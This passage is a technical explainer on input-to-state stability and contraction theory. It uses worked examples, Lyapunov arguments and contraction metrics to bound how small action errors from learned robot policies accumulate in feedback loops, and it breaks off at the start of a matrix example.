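# Contraction theory and input-to-state stability: when small action errors stay bounded in a closed loop

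## What happens to a small action error once it enters a feedback loop?

Contraction theory and input-to-state stability come from control theory, the study of how to steer a system through repeated actions. A controller, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a neural network running a robot arm, acts on the system, and its next action depends on the state that results. If every action is slightly wrong, the system may stay close to the path it would otherwise have followed, or it may drift far from it. The outcome depends on both the size of the errors and how the loop responds to them. The two theories give conditions under which the loop shrinks deviations instead of amplifying them.

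### The parts of the loop

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the system at step t (for a robot arm, its joint angles and velocities). The action u(t) is whatever the controller applies, such as motor commands. The dynamics f turn the two into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

A policy π is the rule that picks an action from the current state, so u(t) = π(x(t)). The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its number of steps is the horizon, H. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) use this set-up in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* to study robots that learn from demonstrations.

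A system runs in open loop when its actions are fixed in advance, and in closed loop when the policy chooses each action based on the current state. A driver who steers through a bend from memory with their eyes shut is in open loop. With their eyes open, they are in closed loop and can correct a drift or overcorrect it.

The action error d(t) is the difference between the action executed and the action intended at that state, and ε stands for its largest size. With errors, the closed loop becomes

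x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)) + d(t)).

The deviation e(t) is the gap at step t between the state reached with the errors and the state the system would have reached without them. It combines the effects of the action errors made at each earlier step.

### Where action errors come from

One source of action error is an inaccurate observation of the state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set up the standard version of this problem, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes and the agent acts on the altered observation, while the environment evolves from the true state. How much the action changes depends on how sensitive the policy is to its input. This sensitivity is usually measured by the Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that two outputs never differ by more than L times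 the difference between their inputs. If L is 5 and the observation is off by 0.002, the action is off by at most 0.01. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, build policies with a limited L for this reason, but their guarantee is about the worst loss of expected reward, not how far the state strays.

Imperfect imitation also produces action errors. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns by supervised training to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, but never does so exactly. Here the action error is the learned policy's action minus the expert's. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the error at states the expert visited from the error of the trajectory when the learned policy controls the system. Ordinary training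 measures only the first.

Rounding is another source of action error. Some robot policies choose each action from a finite list, as a language model chooses words. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) analyses the effect of this rounding. If the range from −1 to 1 is divided into 100 equal bins and the policy always executes the centre of the chosen bin, each action is off by up to 0.01, and more training data does not reduce this error.

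### One number decides

So take 0.01 as the largest action error, and a system whose state is a single number. Let the deviation follow

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + d(t), with e(0) = 0 and |d(t)| ≤ 0.01.

The factor a is what the loop does to a deviation it already has. Writing out the first few steps shows the pattern: e(1) = d(0), then e(2) = a·d(0) + d(1), then e(3) = a²·d(0) + a·d(1) + d(2). Each error enters once, and the loop multiplies it by a at every later step. For positive a, the worst case has all the errors pushing the same way at full size, which gives

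|e(t)| ≤ ε·(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)).

Let S be the sum in brackets. Multiplying S by a raises the power of each term by one, so when we subtract aS from S, everything cancels except the first term of S and the last term of aS. This gives S − aS = 1 − a^t, so S = (1 − a^t)/(1 − a) if a ≠ 1, and S = t if a = 1.

Suppose the deviation starts at zero, and each step multiplies it by a and then adds an error of at most 0.01. With a = 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the system runs. With a = 1, past errors neither fade nor grow, so 100 errors of 0.01 can add up to 1. With a = 1.1, the deviation after 100 steps can reach 0.01 × (1.1^100 − 1)/0.1, or about 1,378.

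| Factor a | Largest deviation after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | just under 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

After ten steps the three loops look much alike. A short test could easily miss the difference.

These are worst cases, and favorable errors reduce the deviation more in some loops than in others. When a = 1, errors that alternate in sign cancel, and the deviation stays within 0.01. When a = 1.1, a single error of 0.01 at the first step still leaves a deviation of about 125 after 99 perfect actions. When a is below 1, the deviation has a ceiling of ε/(1 − a), which rises from 1 at a = 0.99 to 10 at a = 0.999. The exponential form of incremental input-to-state stability extends this kind of ceiling to any two trajectories of a system.

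The factor a depends on the policy as well as the machine. In open loop, deviations in the system x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) grow by 10% each step. The policy u = −0.2x changes the loop to x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t), so the same action errors that could have produced a deviation of 1,378 now produce at most 0.1. Feedback can also destabilize a system that is stable in open loop, as when the policy u = +0.2x raises the factor from 0.9 to 1.1.

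### Why a limit on each action is not a limit on the path

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, give an example of a policy that passes its training test and then fails badly. The state is a point on a plane, and the action is added to it. The demonstrator always moves one unit forward. The learned policy does the same, but adds a sideways step equal to ε plus the state's distance from the nearest point the demonstrator visited.

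On the demonstrator's own states that distance is zero, so the learned action is wrong by exactly ε. When the learned policy controls the system, its deviation after one step is ε. The second step adds ε for the constant error and another ε for the distance, bringing the deviation to 3ε. The deviation is 7ε after three steps and ε(2^t − 1) after t steps, which is the scalar recursion with a = 2. With ε = 0.01, the deviation after ten steps is 10.23.

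In this example, the dynamics alone leave a sideways displacement unchanged. If the action error had stayed within ε at every state the learner reached, the deviation after ten steps would have been at most 0.1. But the error was checked during training only on the demonstrator's line, and off that line the policy steers farther away. The example was built to be as bad as possible, so it doesn't predict how a typical robot would behave. It does show that, in general, we can't conclude that a trajectory is nearly right because each action is nearly right.

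On less contrived tasks, whether an error appears to grow depends partly on how it is measured. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) injected one small action error at a time in twelve simulated robot manipulation tasks and fitted an exponential rate to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. I count growth as clear if the gap at least doubled over the fitting window, with little doubt about the sign of the rate. On a simple lifting task, with the demonstrator's remaining actions replayed in open loop, the gap clearly grew for errors injected at 21.1% of states when Goyal fitted the rate over 24 steps, and at 69.7% when he used only the first eight. It clearly shrank at essentially none, and most of the remaining states were inconclusive.

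The gap between the two percentages shows the risk of using a measured rate in the formula above. Errors tended to spread quickly and then level off, so a factor fitted to the first few steps would badly overstate the deviation after a hundred steps. In real systems, the factor a changes with the state, and once the deviation is large, the linear recursion no longer describes the system.

### From one number to many

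A robot arm's state has many components, and an error in one affects others, so the factor a becomes a matrix A. Near a given state and action, the dynamics are almost linear, so small changes e in the state and w in the action change the next state by about A·e + B·w. The matrices A and B are Jacobians, which hold the partial derivatives of f. Each entry is how much one component of the next state changes per unit change in one component of the current state (for A) or action (for B).

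In closed loop the policy reacts to the deviation too. If K is the policy's own Jacobian, the action changes by K·e plus the action error d. Putting this in gives

e(t+1) ≈ (A + B·K)·e(t) + B·d(t).

The closed-loop Jacobian, the matrix J = A + B·K, now takes the place of a. For a linear system with constant matrices, the formula is exact, and a constant action error δ produces a deviation of Bδ + J·Bδ + J²·Bδ + .... This is the same geometric sum as before, with a matrix in place of the number. Cao and Xie use this case to show that well-behaved open-loop dynamics, which depend on A alone, do not limit A + B·K. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a much stronger negative result for imitation along the same lines.

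To tell whether a matrix J shrinks deviations, we can start with its eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of J is a direction that J only scales, and the eigenvalue λ is the scale factor, so J·v = λ·v. Along that direction, a deviation behaves as in the scalar problem with a = λ. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case deviations rotate as they grow or shrink, and the absolute value of λ takes the place of a. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. If J stays the same at every step and its spectral radius is below 1, every deviation eventually dies out once the errors stop.

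A deviation that eventually fades can first grow large. Suppose each step multiplies the deviation by the matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, but a deviation of size 1 in the second component grows to nearly 7.8 before it fades, because the second component keeps adding to the first. A steady error of 0.01 in the second component leads to a lasting deviation of about 2, twenty times what the scalar loop with a = 0.9 would allow. Later bounds account for this temporary growth with an overshoot constant C, so the deviation after t steps is at most C·ρ^t times the original, with ρ below 1.

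Nonlinear systems are harder to analyze because J changes along the trajectory, so even if its eigenvalues indicate stability at every state, deviations can still grow. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice reduces any deviation to zero. But applying them alternately turns the deviation (1, 0) into (0, 2), then (4, 0), and it continues to quadruple every two steps.

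Norms avoid the trap. A vector norm ‖e‖ measures the size of a deviation, for instance its ordinary length, and the matching matrix norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector. Two stretches in a row can't exceed the product of their norms, even when the matrices differ. So if ‖J‖ ≤ a at every state the comparison passes through, then

‖e(t+1)‖ ≤ a·‖e(t)‖ + ‖B‖·ε,

and for a below 1 the deviation stays under ‖B‖·ε/(1 − a), exactly as in the scalar case apart from the factor ‖B‖ for how strongly actions move the state. (For a nonlinear system the argument needs these limits throughout a region containing both trajectories and the straight lines between them.) The same multiplication rule lets Wu and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole neural network from the norms of its layers, although they note that the result is loose.

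An upper bound on the Jacobian norm throughout such a region also bounds the Lipschitz constant there, so *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) can describe a limit on a policy's reactions in either form. An error bound that uses only a Lipschitz constant L above 1 for the loop grows exponentially with the horizon H. For a learned model fed its own predictions, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound of roughly ε·L^H/(L − 1).

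The norm test never accepts an unstable loop, but it can reject a stable one. The matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9) has a norm of about 2.35 under ordinary length, although its deviations do die out. Weighting the second component forty times as heavily as the first lowers the norm to about 0.925, so every deviation shrinks at every step under the new measure. The action error becomes forty times larger on this scale, at up to 0.4, and the resulting limit on the deviation is about 5.4, while the steady error above produces a deviation of 2. The limit is loose, but it holds for all time, and ordinary length gave no limit.

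## What does input-to-state stability guarantee about disturbed actions?

In a linear loop that shrinks deviations, the effect of a bad start fades, and the effect of steady errors levels off in proportion to their size. Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, extends both properties to nonlinear loops, but without requiring the lasting effect to be proportional to the error.

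### A bound with two parts

Most of the theory uses continuous time, where the dynamics give the state's rate of change, dx/dt = f(x, u), instead of the next state. The input u is anything that enters the system from outside. If we count the policy as part of the system, the only input left is the action error. The equilibrium, placed at x = 0, is a state where the system stays when the input is zero.

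Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, starts from the linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu. If its state fades to zero without input, then

‖x(t)‖ ≤ ‖e^(At)‖·‖x(0)‖ + γ·ε,

where e^(At) is the matrix that turns the starting state into the undisturbed state at time t, ε is the largest input, and γ is a constant. He then argues that stability should not depend on the coordinates in which we happen to describe the system. A nonlinear change of coordinates bends both terms, so the general definition replaces them with curved functions of two kinds:

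- A class K function γ(r) is continuous, equals zero at r = 0 and strictly increases. If it also grows without limit, it belongs to class K∞.
- A class KL function β(r, t) is class K in r at each fixed time t, and for each fixed r it decreases to zero as t grows.

A system is ISS if its solutions exist for all time and there are a β in class KL and a γ in class K∞ such that, for every start and every input no larger than ε,

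‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(ε).

β(r, 0) limits the overshoot from a start at distance r, as *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) explains. After a long time only γ(ε) matters, wherever the system started. If the errors die out, the state goes to zero too, which *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2019) describes as folklore among ISS researchers. This follows from applying the same bound with a late time as the new start, when the remaining errors are tiny.

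The definition requires only that some β and γ exist. Sontag chose this deliberately, but a proof of ISS alone is therefore of limited use to someone running a robot, because γ(0.01) could be a millimetre or a kilometre.

### Why a loop that settles on its own may not be ISS

A linear loop that settles when undisturbed is automatically ISS. Nonlinear loops can fail badly here, and Göksu gives a neat example in a set of course slides:

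dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)·u.

Without input, the state decays to zero from any start. Now let u = 1/√(2t + 2), which begins at about 0.71 and fades to zero, and start at x = √2. The solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2), which grows without bound. (Substituting it into the right-hand side gives −√(2t + 2) + (2t + 3)/√(2t + 2) = 1/√(2t + 2), which is its rate of change.) The state grows even as the errors fade because their influence grows with the square of the state, while the pull back to zero grows only in proportion to it.

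This system has a threshold at a constant error of 0.5. Starting from rest, the state settles at about 0.82 under an error of 0.49, but goes to infinity in about 29 units of time under an error of 0.51.

Weak restoring forces cause failures too. In Sontag's example dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, the pull toward zero never exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 pushes the state outward forever. Sontag also describes a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. It follows constant targets correctly, but some bounded, time-varying targets set off a resonance that grows without limit. Both systems satisfy a weaker condition, integral ISS, in which the bound depends on the input accumulated over time. This bound helps little when a policy is slightly wrong at every step, because the accumulated error keeps growing.

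### How a Lyapunov function proves the bound

We can't check every possible input, so proofs of ISS usually rely on a Lyapunov function. This is a function V(x) that behaves like stored energy: it is zero at the equilibrium and grows with distance from it. In the form that Deng and Wang (2026), in *Regional Input-to-State Stability for Systems on Riemannian Manifolds*, use, V is an ISS-Lyapunov function if there are class K functions α₁, α₂, α₃ and χ with

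α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(‖x‖), and

dV/dt ≤ −α₃(‖x‖) whenever ‖x‖ ≥ χ(‖u‖).

For the global result, α₁ and α₂ must also grow without limit. The second condition requires V to decrease when the state is far from the equilibrium relative to the size of the error. Closer to the equilibrium, it allows the error to increase V.

To derive the ISS bound, suppose the errors never exceed ε. Let c = α₂(χ(ε)), the most V can be at distance χ(ε).

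1. While V is above c, the state must be farther out than χ(ε), so V falls. Its rate of fall is at least α₃(‖x‖), and ‖x‖ can't be small while V is large, so the rate has a minimum that depends only on V. Solving this inequality gives a limit on V, and so on ‖x‖, that shrinks with time. This limit is β.
2. Once V has come down to c, it can't rise above c again. To do so it would have to increase at a state where the second condition makes it decrease.
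3. From then on α₁(‖x‖) ≤ V ≤ c. Undoing α₁ gives ‖x‖ ≤ α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ(ε))), and this is γ(ε).

At every moment the state stays within one of the two limits, so it also stays within their sum. Sontag and Yuan Wang proved the converse in 1995, that every ISS system has an ISS-Lyapunov function. Any ISS system can therefore in principle be proved ISS by finding a V, but the theorem doesn't show how to find one for a particular robot.

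Two ISS systems in series also form an ISS system, because a suitable sum of their Lyapunov functions is a Lyapunov function for the pair. So if an ISS actuator feeds an ISS arm, a bounded error in the actuator's command has a bounded effect on the arm. If the arm's state also feeds back into the actuator, the proof needs an extra condition that keeps the gains around the loop small.

### A loop that is ISS but separates its neighbours

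Take the scalar system

dx/dt = −x³ + u·x.

The error here multiplies the state, as it would if someone had set a feedback coefficient slightly wrong. With V = x²/2, the chain rule gives

dV/dt = x·(−x³ + u·x) = −x⁴ + u·x².

Whenever x² ≥ 2|u|, the last term is at most x⁴/2, so dV/dt ≤ −x⁴/2. This is the decrease condition with χ(r) = √(2r). Since V = x²/2 exactly, α₁ and α₂ are the same function and cancel in step 3, leaving γ(ε) = √(2ε). For the fading part, x⁴/2 equals 2V², and solving dV/dt ≤ −2V² gives V(t) ≤ V(0)/(1 + 2V(0)·t). The complete bound is

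|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|/√(1 + x(0)²·t) + √(2ε).

So the system is ISS for errors of any size, but its gain is nonlinear. With a constant error u = 0.01, a state that starts above zero settles where x³ = 0.01x, at x = 0.1, which is ten times the error but within the proved limit of about 0.14. With u = 0.0001, the state settles at 0.01, a hundred times the error. Making the error a hundred times smaller brings the state only ten times closer to zero, and no constant multiple of the error can bound the state for all small errors.

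When u = 1, the system becomes dx/dt = x − x³. Two runs that start at +0.01 and −0.01 settle at +1 and −1, and |x| exceeds 0.9 in both by time 5.4. The runs have identical inputs and start only 0.02 apart, but they end 2 apart. This is consistent with ISS because both runs stay within the guaranteed distance of zero.

This matters for a policy that is meant to follow a path, because ISS limits only the distance from an equilibrium, not the deviation.

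### Comparing any two trajectories

Incremental ISS, which David Angeli studied in 2002, closes this gap by comparing two runs directly. It requires β and γ such that, for all pairs of starts and all pairs of inputs,

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖u − u′‖).

If the second run stays at the equilibrium with no input, the incremental bound becomes the ordinary ISS bound, so incremental ISS is the stronger property. If the two runs have the same input, the γ term vanishes and they must converge. The cubic system doesn't meet this condition, because two runs that start on opposite sides of zero end 2 apart, however close together they start.

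The cubic system still fails with smaller errors, because any constant u above zero sends the two runs to +√u and −√u. Smaller errors do reduce the final gap, which is 0.2 at u = 0.01. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) includes a definition for such cases, incremental input-to-state practical stability, which adds a fixed constant to the right-hand side of the bound. The cubic system satisfies this definition if the inputs have a fixed maximum size. This weaker guarantee may be enough for a robot with a few centimetres of clearance.

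### The exponential form and its gain

Recent theory on learned policies often uses a stricter version in discrete time, which Simchowitz and colleagues describe as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 0 to t − 1. As in the scalar loop, each input difference enters once and then fades, here with the factor C to allow for overshoot. The definition applies to the open-loop dynamics, with whole actions as inputs, or to the closed loop f(x, π(x) + u), with action errors as inputs.

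For the deviation e(t), take the closed loop, start both runs at the same state, and give one of them errors of at most ε and the other none. The first term disappears, and the geometric sum gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ C·ε·(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(t−1)) = C·ε·(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ) ≤ C·ε/(1 − ρ).

The last expression doesn't contain t, so the same bound holds at every step. The factor C/(1 − ρ) is the gain. With C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for ρ = 0.9 and 2.0 for ρ = 0.99. A single error of 0.01 shifts the next state by at most 0.02. Twenty steps later, the remaining shift is at most 0.0024 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.016 for ρ = 0.99.

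The bound assumes that the errors stay within ε at every state the disturbed run reaches. In the example by Lazzati and colleagues, the policy's errors exceed ε after its first step.

Where would C and ρ come from? *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) derives such constants for the ordinary, non-incremental bound from a Lyapunov function Q. The fading part is easy to follow. Suppose Q(x) always lies between μ‖x‖² and L‖x‖², and an undisturbed step multiplies it by at most 0.81. After t steps, μ‖x(t)‖² ≤ 0.81^t·L‖x(0)‖², and taking square roots gives

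‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(L/μ)·0.9^t·‖x(0)‖.

If L is four times μ, the overshoot constant is 2 and the decay factor is 0.9. The overshoot constant therefore depends on how unevenly Q weights different directions. The paper keeps a separate constant for the inputs, whereas *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* merges it with the overshoot constant into one C for clarity. This C must be at least as large as both, so it can overstate the effect of errors when actions barely move the state.

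The constants aren't unique either. In the earlier loop, which multiplies deviations by the matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.9), ρ = 0.9 is impossible because the temporary growth adds a factor that eventually exceeds any fixed C. With ρ = 0.95, a C of about 15.1 is enough, and errors of 0.01 that act directly on the state give a ceiling of about 3. The true worst case is close to 2 and the weighted norm gave 5.4, so C and ρ give a fairly good bound here.

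### Guarantees that hold only nearby

Few real systems satisfy any of these bounds for every state and every error. A walking robot, for example, can recover from a small push but not from lying on its back. Local ISS requires the bound to hold only for runs that start near the equilibrium and have sufficiently small errors. Under mild smoothness conditions, a loop is locally ISS if it is asymptotically stable without disturbances, meaning that after a small displacement it stays close to the equilibrium and eventually settles back to it. Göksu's runaway example is also locally ISS. With a constant error of 0.01, every run that starts between zero and about 99.99 settles near 0.01, and any run that starts higher escapes to infinity.

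Local ISS alone doesn't tell us how near is near enough. Regional ISS, as Deng and Wang define it, requires a stated set of starts and a stated limit on the errors. Their simplest example is

dx/dt = −(1/4 + ½·cos t)·x + u,

where the state must stay between −1 and 1. The pull toward zero reverses for part of each cycle, so |x| can grow for a while even with no error. They take V = e^(sin t)·x², which always lies between x²/e and e·x², with e ≈ 2.718. If |u| is below 1/8 and |x| is at least 8|u|, V falls.

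At the edge, where |x| = 1, V is at least 1/e. A run that starts with |x| below 1/e, about 0.37, has an initial V below e·(1/e)² = 1/e. The proof also requires 8|u| < 1/e, or |u| below about 0.046, so that the errors are too small to raise V to 1/e. Every run that meets both limits stays inside |x| < 1 for all time.

Without errors, the state can grow by a factor of at most about 1.41 before the pull toward zero returns, so any start within about 0.71 is safe. The proof is cautious and certifies only about half of that range. A different V might certify more, and Deng and Wang show in another example that measuring distance differently also changes the estimated region.

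Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) use a local form of incremental ISS for imitation learning in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*. Simple feedback controllers pull the robot back toward a demonstrated trajectory, and the bound has to hold only for starts within a fixed distance of that trajectory and for errors below a fixed size. They prove that it does when the dynamics are smooth and the feedback stabilizes the linear approximation along the demonstration, which is far easier to arrange than stability everywhere.

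A local bound also has to fit inside its own region. Suppose the exponential bound holds only while the deviation is at most r. Then we need C·ε/(1 − ρ) ≤ r, or ε ≤ r·(1 − ρ)/C. With C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the errors must stay within 0.005. Errors of 0.01 would give a ceiling of 0.2, which lies outside the region where the formula is valid, so there is no guarantee at all. (The distance to the nearest unsafe state may set a tighter limit.)

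### From pairs of trajectories to tiny deviations

Incremental ISS concerns every pair of trajectories, and nobody can simulate them all. Contraction analysis instead compares infinitesimally close trajectories, often using a contraction metric, a measure of distance that can change with the state. Researchers have long known that contraction can establish incremental ISS. *Backstepping controller synthesis and characterizations of incremental stability* (2012), for example, uses contraction metrics as one of its tests. It was less clear to what extent incremental ISS implies contraction.

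In *Input-to-State Stability Implications in Contraction Theory*, Kawano and Bullo (2026) study incremental bounds in which one overshoot constant multiplies both the starting difference and the input term, as in the exponential form above. They prove that a system satisfies such a bound if and only if its variational system, the linear equations for a tiny deviation along a trajectory, satisfies an ISS-type bound.

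The variational bound implies the incremental one because two runs can be joined by a continuous family of runs whose starting states and inputs change gradually from one to the other. The variational bound limits the tiny deviation between neighbouring runs, and adding up these limits bounds the whole gap. Conversely, letting the gap between two runs shrink to zero turns the incremental bound into the variational one.

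Kawano and Bullo also prove a second equivalence, between a contraction condition on tiny deviations and a Lyapunov condition on pairs of trajectories. The two equivalences don't combine into one, because the incremental bound implies one version of the contraction condition but follows from another. These versions differ only in the Lipschitz constant that limits how strongly the dynamics react to a change in input, so the remaining gap concerns how much an action error counts, not whether deviations fade. The results require the dynamics to be only once continuously differentiable, and similar results hold in discrete time. If the overshoot constant is 1, so that deviations never grow even temporarily, the contraction condition reduces to the standard norm test, which we can apply state by state without computing any trajectories.

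## How does contraction analysis test whether nearby trajectories converge?

In contraction analysis, we check one matrix inequality at each state to draw conclusions about every pair of trajectories. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine made it a tool of control engineering in 1998. *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle* (Manchester and Slotine, 2012) traces the basic convergence results back to work by Lewis in 1949.

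### The equation for a tiny displacement

Write the closed loop in continuous time as dx/dt = f(x, t), with the policy inside f. The dependence on t allows for a target that moves. Now take one run at x and another at x + δx, where δx is a tiny displacement. The two runs change at the rates f(x, t) and f(x + δx, t), and for a tiny displacement the difference between these is J·δx, where J is the closed-loop Jacobian. So

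dδx/dt = J(x, t)·δx.

This is the variational equation. It is linear in δx however complicated f is. But J changes as the run moves, so its eigenvalues can mislead us, as they did for the two alternating matrices. (In continuous time the entries of J are rates, so a shrinking displacement means a negative rate instead of a factor below 1.)

By the product rule, the squared length of the displacement, δxᵀδx, changes at the rate δxᵀ(J + Jᵀ)δx. If the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is at most −λ at every state, the length falls at least as fast as e^(−λt). This plain contraction test is the continuous-time counterpart of the norm test, and it also rejects many stable loops.

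### Letting the ruler vary

A better choice of ruler rescues many of these loops. A contraction metric M(x) is a positive definite matrix that sets the squared length of a displacement at x to δxᵀM(x)δx. We can always write M = ΘᵀΘ, so this is the ordinary squared length of the rescaled displacement Θδx. The metric may change from state to state, and the product rule then gives one more term. The rescaled length falls at least as fast as e^(−λt) if

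Ṁ + JᵀM + MJ ⪯ −2λM

at every state, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the trajectory. The sign ⪯ means that for every δx, the left side placed between δxᵀ and δx gives a number no larger than the right side does. The factor 2 appears because M measures squared length.

In discrete time, where x⁺ is the next state, the condition is

JᵀM(x⁺)J ⪯ ρ²M(x), with ρ below 1.

Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, also write this as a bound on a matrix norm, ‖Θ(x⁺)·J·Θ(x)⁻¹‖ ≤ ρ. When we multiply these matrices along a trajectory, each Θ cancels with the inverse from the next step, leaving only the factors at the two ends. The rescaling can therefore change at every step without disrupting this cancellation.

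A one-dimensional loop shows why a varying metric helps:

dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²), for x between −2 and 2.

Every trajectory of dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) goes to zero, but beyond |x| = 1, trajectories farther from zero move inward more slowly. A trajectory at 2 moves inward at a speed of 0.4 and one at 1.5 at about 0.46, so the gap between them grows at first and the contraction test with unweighted distance fails. A constant M doesn't help, because in one dimension it cancels from both sides of the inequality. Choosing M(x) = (1 + x²)² gives the rescaled displacement z = (1 + x²)·δx. Differentiating z and substituting the dynamics gives dz/dt = −δx = −z/(1 + x²). Since 1 + x² is at most 5 for |x| ≤ 2, z shrinks at a rate of at least 0.2 on that interval.

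### What the overshoot constant is for

The shrinking length is measured in the metric, and we want to know about ordinary distance. Suppose aI ⪯ M(x) ⪯ bI at every state, with a above zero. The rescaled length of a displacement then lies between √a and √b times its ordinary length, which gives an overshoot constant of √(b/a), just as the limits on the Lyapunov function Q did:

‖δx(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a)·e^(−λt)·‖δx(0)‖.

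In the one-dimensional example, the metric M ranges from 1 to 25, so the overshoot constant is 5. The gap between neighbouring trajectories never actually grows by more than a quarter, so this constant greatly overstates the temporary growth.

The lower limit a also prevents false conclusions of convergence. For example, two runs of dx/dt = 1 keep the same gap forever, yet the metric M(x) = e^(−2x) satisfies the inequality with λ = 1. This happens because the runs move toward larger x, where the same gap has a smaller length under M. *Contraction Analysis and Control of Polynomial Dynamical Systems* (2026) requires uniform bounds on M for this reason.

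### From tiny displacements to whole trajectories

To compare two runs that start a finite distance apart, we can again join them by a continuous family of runs, this time starting from the straight line between the two initial states. These runs form a moving curve. Each tiny piece of it shrinks in the metric, and so does the curve's total length ℓ(t):

ℓ(t) ≤ e^(−λt)·ℓ(0).

At the start, ℓ(0) is at most √b times the distance between the two states. Later, the distance between the runs is at most ℓ(t)/√a. Together these give

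‖x₁(t) − x₀(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a)·e^(−λt)·‖x₁(0) − x₀(0)‖.

In discrete time, ρ^t replaces e^(−λt). This is the fading part of exponential incremental ISS, with C = √(b/a).

The runs approach each other, but they need not approach any fixed point. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example dx/dt = −x + e^t, which contracts at rate 1 with M = 1 even though every run eventually grows without limit. We can therefore look for a metric without knowing where the loop will settle. Manchester and Slotine consider this a practical advantage over Lyapunov functions because uncertainty about the dynamics can move the equilibrium, and an engineer generally has to build a Lyapunov function around a known equilibrium.

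Conversely, if tiny displacements fade exponentially along every trajectory with the same constants, then a suitable metric exists. In discrete time we can build one by adding up a displacement's squared lengths at the current and all future steps, with step k weighted by ρ^(−2k). The sum is finite if ρ is slightly larger than the true decay factor. After one step the first term drops out and the rest is ρ² times what it was, so the total shrinks by at least that factor. But this construction requires knowing all the future trajectories, which we were trying to avoid. In practice people guess a form for M and search for a metric of that form that works.

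### Adding the action errors

An action error shifts the next state from where it would have been. Let L_u be the largest ratio of that shift to the size of the error, so an error of at most ε shifts the next state by at most L_u·ε. *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise* (2026) uses the same kind of constant for the strength of an input.

Start a disturbed run and an undisturbed run at the same state, and follow the curve that joins them. One step of the undisturbed dynamics shortens the curve to at most ρ·ℓ(t). The action error then shifts one end, and a short straight segment from the old end to the new one completes the curve again. In the metric this segment is at most √b·L_u·ε long. Hence

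ℓ(t+1) ≤ ρ·ℓ(t) + √b·L_u·ε.

This is the scalar recursion from the start of the report with ρ in place of a. Summing the geometric series and dividing by √a gives

‖e(t)‖ ≤ √(b/a)·L_u·ε·(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ) ≤ √(b/a)·L_u·ε/(1 − ρ).

In continuous time, the lasting deviation is at most √(b/a)·L_u·ε/λ, where L_u now relates the error to the state's rate of change. Tsukamoto and colleagues derive both limits for disturbances that act directly on the state (L_u = 1). The limit grows in proportion to actuator strength and to the overshoot constant. In continuous time, halving the contraction rate doubles the limit.

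So far only one of the runs has errors. Incremental ISS compares two disturbed runs, so the metric inequality must hold for the loop f(x, π(x) + d) with every constant error d in the permitted range. The curve then shrinks whichever error is acting, and the added segment has length at most √b·L_u times the difference between the two errors. This gives the exponential form of incremental ISS, with C equal to the larger of √(b/a) and √(b/a)·L_u.

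These are worst-case limits, and random errors cause smaller deviations. In the scalar loop with a = 0.99, independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 produce a deviation with a standard deviation of about 0.07, whereas constant errors of 0.01 produce a worst-case deviation of 1. Tsukamoto and colleagues derive a mean-square limit for white noise, which also contains the ratio b/a. For a learned policy, though, the worst-case limit is usually safer. A deterministic network makes the same error each time it receives the same state, so its errors can easily point in the same direction.

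### A stable loop that amplifies an error a hundredfold

Take a loop that multiplies the deviation at every step by the matrix

J with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9).

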